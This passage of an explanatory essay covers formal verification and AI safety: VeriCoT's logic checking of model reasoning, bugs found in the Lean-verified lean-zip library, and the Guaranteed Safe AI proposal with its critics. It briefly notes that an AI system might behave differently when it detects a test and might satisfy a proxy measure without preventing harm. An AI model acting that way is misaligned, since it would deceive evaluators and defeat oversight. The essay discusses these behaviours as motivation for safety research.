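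Validity limits how much doubt reaches the conclusion. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false, so the probability of a false conclusion is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If each of the five premises is 95% likely to be true, the probability that Charlie qualifies is at least 75%. With 20 such premises, the sum reaches 100% and the bound gives no assurance.

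Only the premises contribute to this bound, however many steps the proof has.

### How VeriCoT finds missing premises

Ordinary arguments leave many premises unstated. VeriCoT, which Feng and colleagues developed with Amazon Web Services, tries to find them in a language model's written reasoning. It handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, reusing earlier predicates and adding new ones where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
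2. The solver Z3 checks whether the statements accepted so far contradict the step.
3. If they don't, Z3 checks whether they imply it. If they do, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, a language model suggests premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with what it has accepted. If the remaining premises still don't imply the step, VeriCoT marks it as ungrounded.
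5. As an optional extra, a language model judges whether the source supports each premise or, for common sense, whether the premise is acceptable.

In the benefits example, one step is "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023". The facts about Charlie don't imply this, so the model supplies the age rule as common sense, and Z3 confirms the step. The next step is that a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's broader rule, which covers everyone under 21.

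Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", but the premises they list don't contradict that step. The age rule sets only an upper limit of 18, so an age of 10 satisfies both the rule and the step. For a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one. Without it, the step is ungrounded rather than contradictory. The step fails either way, but the mistake shows how easily a reader can assume a premise that isn't stated.

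A model that looks for premises to support a step can invent a convenient one. In the version where Charlie is a student, it might add that students always reside at their family home. Z3 would then pass the step, even though the added premise is only an assumed answer to the legal question. But the assumption would be in writing, so an official could challenge it.

### How much reasoning passes, and how often is it right?

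Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles, tax-law questions and biomedical questions. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Right answers when it passed | Right answers when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | About 61% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | About 79% |
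| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | About 80% |

Passing VeriCoT's check was a strong sign that an answer was right for the puzzles, but a weak one for the biomedical questions. In tax law, VeriCoT approved the reasoning for fewer than one question in six, and about one in eight of the approved answers was wrong. The accuracy figures cover only the answers, so they don't show how often the approved reasoning was correct.

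Most failures were ungrounded steps. An untranslatable step gets no verdict on its logic at all.

When the researchers turned off the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% for the puzzles, 2.9% for biomedicine and 0.6% for tax law, so nearly all the approvals depended on premises that a language model had written. The judging model rejected about 16% of the common-sense premises in tax law and 7% of those in biomedicine.

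When the model revised its reasoning using VeriCoT's feedback, the tax-law pass rate rose to 25.2%, but the accuracy of the answers that passed fell to 85.5%. VeriCoT also helped select training data. A small model's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 47.5% to 51.1% after training on reasoning that passed the check, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen reasoning.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated reasoning follows from the premises it inferred. Newer models would probably translate more steps correctly, but a better translation can't make a medical premise true or settle what "reside with" means.

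### Software as an intermediate case

Programs are closer to mathematics than benefits claims are, because code in a well-defined language has an exact meaning. A programmer can state a property of the code in Lean and prove it for every input. The proof doesn't establish whether that property is what users need, or whether the compiler, runtime and hardware execute the code as intended.

In 2026, AI agents converted zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean. De Moura (2026) reports in the slides *Lean* that the new version, lean-zip, passed the library's test suite and that the AI proved the code correct. The main theorem states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In a later version (Lean, 2026), users can choose the size limit.

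This theorem alone would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the input or readable by other programs. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format and checksums.

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip. He describes the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it fail.

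After more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs outside the proved part:

- A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item. Lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems, requested that much memory without checking the size against the actual file. A 156-byte file claiming to contain several exabytes could therefore crash the program.
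- Lean's runtime calculated the memory for an array of *n* bytes as 24 + *n*, using 64-bit arithmetic. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes, but allowed a program to read far more data into that space.

Lean's release notes for 14 April record a fix for the runtime bug, which had affected every version of Lean 4. Lean-zip's proofs could not have revealed the bug, because they relied on the assumption that the runtime worked.

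The experiment is good evidence that the proved code was reliable, but the proofs were not the only reason. Lean prevents many memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved anything about, and the agent was mainly looking for these errors. A theorem about the parser's use of memory could have exposed the first bug, but someone would have had to think of stating it.

### Proofs about an AI system's effects

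Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to extend this kind of assurance to what AI systems do in the physical world. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

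Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee. Testers may miss a dangerous input, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof covers every situation that the world model allows.

The world model can specify a range of possible human actions instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. For example, a model for a self-driving car might assume only that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the car needs three seconds to stop, the pedestrian could cover 6 metres in that time. Keeping every pedestrian more than 6 metres from the car's path would then rule out a collision without predicting where people will walk.

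The model itself can still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a system that operates for *n* time steps. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe in the model will satisfy its specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *ε* is 0.1%, this gives about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as for a long proof with a fallible step checker, but here the errors are in the world model. This decline is one reason to approve a system for a short period and then verify it again.

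Specifications raise the same difficulty as the phrase "reside with". Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something measurable, but a capable system may satisfy the measure without preventing harm. Safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. For example, a self-driving car's developers can define a collision even if they can't define correct recognition of every object the camera sees.

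### Can anyone build the world model?

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Much of her reply concerns objections Andrew Dickson published in 2024. Dickson argues that proofs about physical systems are really proofs about simplified models of them. For instance, engineers verified onboard software for the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself.

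He applies the same argument to machines that synthesize DNA. To prove that such a machine can't produce anything dangerous, someone would need a model of how each possible product affects the human body and detailed data about the body's initial state. Better theorem provers don't supply either one. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to establish that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden defects or backdoors.

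Ammann replies that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. She suggests that researchers could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body. They could compare every protein the virus produces with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus would pass. This test would err on the side of caution and reject some useful gene therapies.

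This answers the objection that a guarantee requires complete initial data, but someone still has to show that the simplified model leaves out nothing dangerous. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says biological proofs of this kind require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The specification can also be too narrow. For example, a virus that destroys wheat could pass Ammann's test and still cause a famine.

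If developers make a model cautious enough to be sound, it may forbid too much to be useful. On an ordinary street, people walk within 6 metres of passing cars all the time, so the car in the earlier example could hardly move. Allowing it to drive requires stronger assumptions about pedestrians, which can be false. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

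Monitoring a system in operation is useful even with a guarantee, although the commenter also said that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect observations that contradict the model. Ammann proposes that the system switch to a more cautious backup controller when this happens. This works only if the monitor detects the problem early enough for the backup to prevent the harm.

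Dalrymple and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. They argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weak because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

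Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. Writing those assumptions down lets outsiders challenge them. Ammann accepts that the method doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for software and for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

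### What happened to the proposal

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the work because general models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

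According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. The first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 plan as the new director, Ammann gives a further reason for the change. She thinks countries are less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should run only behind verified safeguards.

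None of these reasons concerns the difficulty of modelling the physical world, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right, though it does mean his view will be tested less. There is already better evidence for software. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

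Work on world models continues outside the programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a priority, but notes that they are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) discusses systems that learn a model from experience and can measure some of its errors.

The review *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. A system can correctly predict the effects of its actions and still do harm if a sensor gives it the wrong starting state or its controls don't carry out the chosen action.
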